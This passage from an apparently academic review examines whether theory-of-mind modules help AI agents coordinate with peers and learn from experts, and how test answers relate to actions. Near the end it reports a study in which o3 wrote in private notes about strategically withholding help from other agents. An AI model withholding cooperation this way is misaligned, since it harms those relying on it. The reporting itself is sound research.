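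The best evidence for the module comes from games against an opponent that always plays whatever would have beaten your previous move. If you played rock, it plays paper next, so you should play scissors. A player who only counts the opponent's moves would struggle to find this pattern, because those moves depend on the player's own. Hypothetical Minds reliably earned a positive reward against this opponent, while most baselines didn't, and the full module did especially well. This is a real benefit from modelling another player, though the result comes from a few episodes with a language model that is now old.

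### Two agents that outguess each other

When one agent models another, it matters whether the other is also modelling it. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, show this with a game in which two players, who can't talk beforehand, each choose A or B. Both get 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

As with Callaghan and colleagues' learners, an agent assumes that its partner is one level below it, and a level 0 agent doesn't model its partner at all. Suppose both agents use the same language model, which picks A by default. Two level 0 agents both pick A and score nothing. If one moves up to level 1, it predicts A and picks B, and they score every time. But if both move up, both predict A and pick B, so they score nothing again.

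Mu and colleagues tested every pairing on this game and on three tasks where agents had to avoid blocking each other or cook together. The table shows points out of 75 for the game when players remember only the last round, and average steps for the other tasks. Pairs that didn't finish count as taking the maximum of 30 steps in the corridors or 100 in the kitchen.

| Levels of the two agents | Choosing A or B (points) | Wider corridors (steps) | Narrower corridors (steps) | Kitchen (steps) |
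|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 48.9 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |

Adding a theory-of-mind module to one agent turns failure into success, but adding it to both brings most of the failure back. An ablation with only one kind of partner could have produced either result, depending on the partner. Earlier researchers had also found that deeper reasoning about others didn't always help, and blamed language models' limited ability or overthinking. Mu and colleagues argue that agents coordinate when their levels of theory-of-mind reasoning are exactly one apart.

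In the A or B game, though, success depends only on whether the agents' levels are odd or even. A level 2 agent expects its partner to pick B, so it picks A, just as a level 0 agent does. By the same reasoning, a level 3 agent would pick B and coordinate perfectly with a level 0 partner, although Mu and colleagues would call the pair mismatched. Two similar agents need some way to stop making the same choice, and theory of mind is an elaborate one. If both agents tossed a coin after every failure and repeated their choice after every success, they would average about 70 of the 75 points without modelling each other.

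Mu and colleagues' solution is an agent that keeps three models of its partner, one for each level, and acts on whichever has predicted best so far. They report that it coordinates well with different kinds of partner.

All of this concerns peers. A pragmatic learner with a literal teacher also assumes the wrong depth of reasoning, and Milli and Dragan showed that this makes it less accurate. But teachers and learners have different jobs, so they seldom have the problem of two identical agents stepping the same way. The losses in the table are therefore probably much larger than a learner should expect.

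### When predicting teammates makes little difference

Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found mixed effects in another cooperative task. Three language-model agents supplied food, medicine and security to the districts of a small city, taking up to seven turns each. The score was the districts' average health at the end. The researchers could have each agent write what it expected the others to do, write its own beliefs about the city for a logic program to check, or do both.

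Kostka and Chudziak tried every combination of the two sections with five models. GPT-4o did well in all of them, including the one with neither section, so predicting its teammates could improve its results only a little. Llama 3.1 8B did best with only the predictions and worst without them. They call the effect of theory of mind inconsistent, and suggest that less capable models often predict wrongly and then miscoordinate. That doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, gained so much.

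The task may also have left the module little to infer about teammates, because agents posted their planned actions and requests in a shared memory that the others could read.

### Learning from experts without a theory-of-mind module

The next two studies do concern learning from a teacher, if "teacher" includes an expert that performs its own task while a learner watches. Neither gives the learner a component for modelling mental states.

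Ndousse and colleagues put agents in a small grid world with three identical goal tiles. An agent earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches and for each later tile it reaches in the right order, and loses 1.5 for a wrong tile. Nobody tells it the order, which changes between episodes. After the first tile, a guess is right half the time, so guessing loses 0.25 points per tile on average. An agent that hasn't yet learned to remember the order scores best by stopping after one tile, and every agent that trained alone ended up doing that.

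Other agents in the same world already knew how to discover the order and follow it. They had no reason to teach, since they gained nothing if the learner did well. An ordinary reinforcement learner did not learn from them because its updates depend on the reward it receives. When it sees an expert do something useful but earns nothing itself, it has almost nothing to learn from.

With the auxiliary loss, the sight of the expert became something the network had to predict. The comparison used five random seeds per method:

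| Learner | Experts present | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts its next view | No | Never more than 1 point |
| No auxiliary loss | Yes | Never more than 1 point |
| Reconstructs its current view | Yes | Better than 1 point |
| Predicts its next view | Yes | Best, with most seeds overtaking the experts |

The successful learners overtook the experts by waiting while an expert tried out the tiles and paid the penalties, then following once the order was clear. But results were all or nothing, with some seeds reaching expert level and others failing completely, so Ndousse and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. (They also contradict themselves on one detail: a figure caption credits the reconstruction loss with four out of five seeds that beat the experts, while the text gives the prediction loss the better results.)

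This strategy also worked in new environments. In a world with four goals and in a maze, learners that used cues from the experts there did better than agents trained alone. They also did better than imitation learners, which had copied the original experts' actions and did worse than those experts in every environment. However, one learner came to depend on experts and gradually lost the ability to manage alone, until Ndousse and colleagues changed its training so that experts were absent three quarters of the time. It then did well both with and without experts.

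Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, took the idea into a simulated 3D world with hills and obstacles, and asked whether a learner could remember a demonstration after the expert had left. They measured this with

$$\text{CT} = \frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

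$E$ is the expert's score, and the $A$ terms are the learner's scores when the expert stays for the whole episode, is never there, or leaves halfway. A learner that ignores the expert gets about 0. One that follows perfectly but forgets everything gets 0.75, because it still earns half the points when the expert leaves halfway. One that follows and remembers gets about 1.

The learner's network had a memory, and an auxiliary loss trained it to predict the position of a scripted expert. The expert was present for part of each episode and then vanished, so remembering helped the learner. The training program made the worlds harder as the learner improved. In tests with ten seeds, removing the memory, the expert or the position loss reduced the learner's score to zero. When the expert stayed for the whole episode during training, the learner could follow but not remember. *Learning Robust Real-Time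 Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier account of the work, reports a final CT of 0.85 on the easier unseen tasks, with routes recorded from a person as the demonstrations.

The same paper explains why such learning needs hidden information. If the learner could see everything that determines its reward, and treated each situation separately, it would learn nothing new from the expert's behaviour. In both studies, the order of the goals was hidden and wrong guesses reduced the learner's reward, so it could benefit from watching the expert's movements.

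### What the expert-following agents represent

Ndousse and colleagues argue that their learner models others implicitly, because it can't predict its next view without predicting the expert. That is plausible, but they didn't check whether the network represents goals or beliefs.

Bhoopchand and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect from their network's memory whether an expert was present. They found a single "social neuron" that clearly encodes the expert's presence, and another neuron that responds when the learner is inside a goal. Detecting an expert is much less than modelling what she wants or believes, and they leave open whether this kind of training could produce theory of mind.

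The learner's behaviour suggests that it did not model the expert's knowledge. In 1,000 trials where two directions around the goals were equally good, it went the expert's way in every lap it completed. When the expert demonstrated a wrong route, the learner followed it even after the expert had gone, although it lost a point for each wrong goal. A learner that modelled the expert's knowledge could have used those penalties as evidence that the expert was mistaken. Bhoopchand and colleagues attribute this to training with nearly perfect experts, and suggest that a mixture of good and bad experts might produce a more selective learner.

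It is also unclear whether the agent remembers the order of the goals or just a path through the landscape. Moving the goals when the expert leaves would test this. An agent that had learned "red, then blue, then green" would adapt to the new positions, while one that had memorised a path would walk to where the goals used to be.

If, as these results suggest, reward, memory and a simple prediction task are enough for an agent to learn from a competent expert, a theory-of-mind module is worth adding only if it helps in harder cases, such as when the expert has other goals or false beliefs.

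### Other reasons why an agent with a module might do better

A module brings more than a model of other minds, and most ablations remove everything it brings at once.

**Extra computation.** With its default settings, Hypothetical Minds makes eight calls to the language model each time it uses the module, until it has a validated hypothesis. After that it needs two. Simply splitting one prompt into several consistently improved its play, although both versions asked about the opponent's strategy, so some of the gain may come from working in smaller steps. The closest thing to a control is Reflexion, a baseline that spends extra calls on criticising its own play. It came second in the two-player rock, paper, scissors game, but Hypothetical Minds still beat it in every scenario. (Cross and colleagues found that the most expensive episodes went worse, which doesn't settle the matter, because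 an agent that finds a good hypothesis early stops paying for new ones.)

Asking a language model to reason before it acts can greatly change its behaviour, even when the prompt doesn't mention other agents' minds. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of cooperation between language-model agents, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 93 percentage points less in a trust game when it had to reason first than when it gave only its action. This was the most extreme case for that model, and in simpler games strong models often cooperated fully either way. A theory-of-mind prompt also makes a model write more before it acts, so in a fair baseline the model should write about as much on some other subject.

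Ndousse and colleagues largely rule out extra parameters as the explanation for their learner's gains. The same network with the same prediction task learned nothing useful when it trained alone, so size wasn't enough. Their reconstruction loss is a better control, because it uses extra layers and the same images but doesn't require predicting what anyone will do. It captured part of the gain, which suggests that some of the benefit came from representing the scene better. The rest can't all be attributed to modelling the expert, because the network predicts the whole view. One could test this by erasing the expert from the images it has to predict.

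**Extra information.** The network in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) learns to predict a partner's intentions in a cooking game, such as picking up an onion, from labels that the game provides. No such labels exist for a person in a real kitchen. An agent trained without the labels may lose because it had less information, rather than because it had no model of minds. Bhoopchand and colleagues' position loss has a milder form of this problem. It used the expert's true position during training, which the ablated learner never received, though neither learner needed it afterwards.

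**Some partners don't need modelling.** Some Melting Pot opponents always make the same choice, the 3D experts were nearly always right, and the city agents announced their plans. In such tests, a module may look useless because there is nothing to infer, or useful because the baseline lacks a simple rule, such as the coin toss, that would have done just as well.

Among studies of learning from another agent, Ying and colleagues' treasure hunt still comes closest to avoiding these problems. In that study, inferring the expert's goals and beliefs lowered the average cost of a game. The goal-prediction network in block stacking showed that a separate module isn't always the best way to add this ability.

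### Answering questions about minds and acting on the answers

Theory-of-mind tests may not be an adequate substitute for these experiments. In a typical question, someone leaves an object in one place, somebody else moves it while she is away, and the model has to predict where she will look for it. Language models have done well on many such questions. In a survey in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Hieu Minh Nguyen reports scores comparable to those of adults on some standard tasks. But Nguyen warns that most of these tests consist only of questions and answers, and that the material may have been in the models' training data.

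Small changes to a question can reveal how fragile the ability is. In one classic story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", so a person who sees only the label expects chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would expect chocolate. But later researchers found that many such errors disappear if the story says that the person can see through the bag. The model may have lacked a fact about bags rather than theory of mind, so a wrong answer isn't conclusive either.

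Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether the model's answers were consistent with one another. GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of people's actions were often inconsistent with the mental states it inferred. If an agent's inferences about someone's beliefs aren't connected even to its predictions of what that person will do, there is little reason to expect them to guide the agent's own actions.

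A question about beliefs also prompts the model to think about someone's mind. An agent choosing an action has to work out for itself that this would help. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), GPT-4o-mini had to choose a suitable action in a simulated situation instead of answering a question about beliefs. Its accuracy was low throughout, with no significant difference between tasks about what someone believes and tasks about what someone believes another person believes. GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and larger ones may do better.

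*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a gap between competence and performance in more capable models. In one of its examples, coding agents that receive vague instructions seldom ask what the user meant, and carry on confidently. A model might answer correctly if asked whether the user had given enough information, but the agent still writes the wrong program.

An agent can also understand the others well enough and choose not to help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 private notes that language-model agents wrote before acting in a task where helping had no downside for them. OpenAI's o3 wrote openly about withholding help or something similar in 39.3% of its notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The paper attributes the lack of help to strategy rather than misunderstanding. The notes may not reflect the real cause of a model's actions, but a low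 score in a task like this is poor evidence that the agent can't model others.

An agent can score well on a question set and badly on a task, or the reverse. A more direct test would be to change the agent's estimate of what somebody believes and check whether its action changes accordingly. Nguyen's survey describes similar work on language models, in which researchers found internal representations of other people's beliefs, and altering them significantly affected the models' answers about false beliefs. Doing the same to an agent that is learning from a mistaken teacher would show whether it uses its estimate of the teacher's beliefs when it acts.
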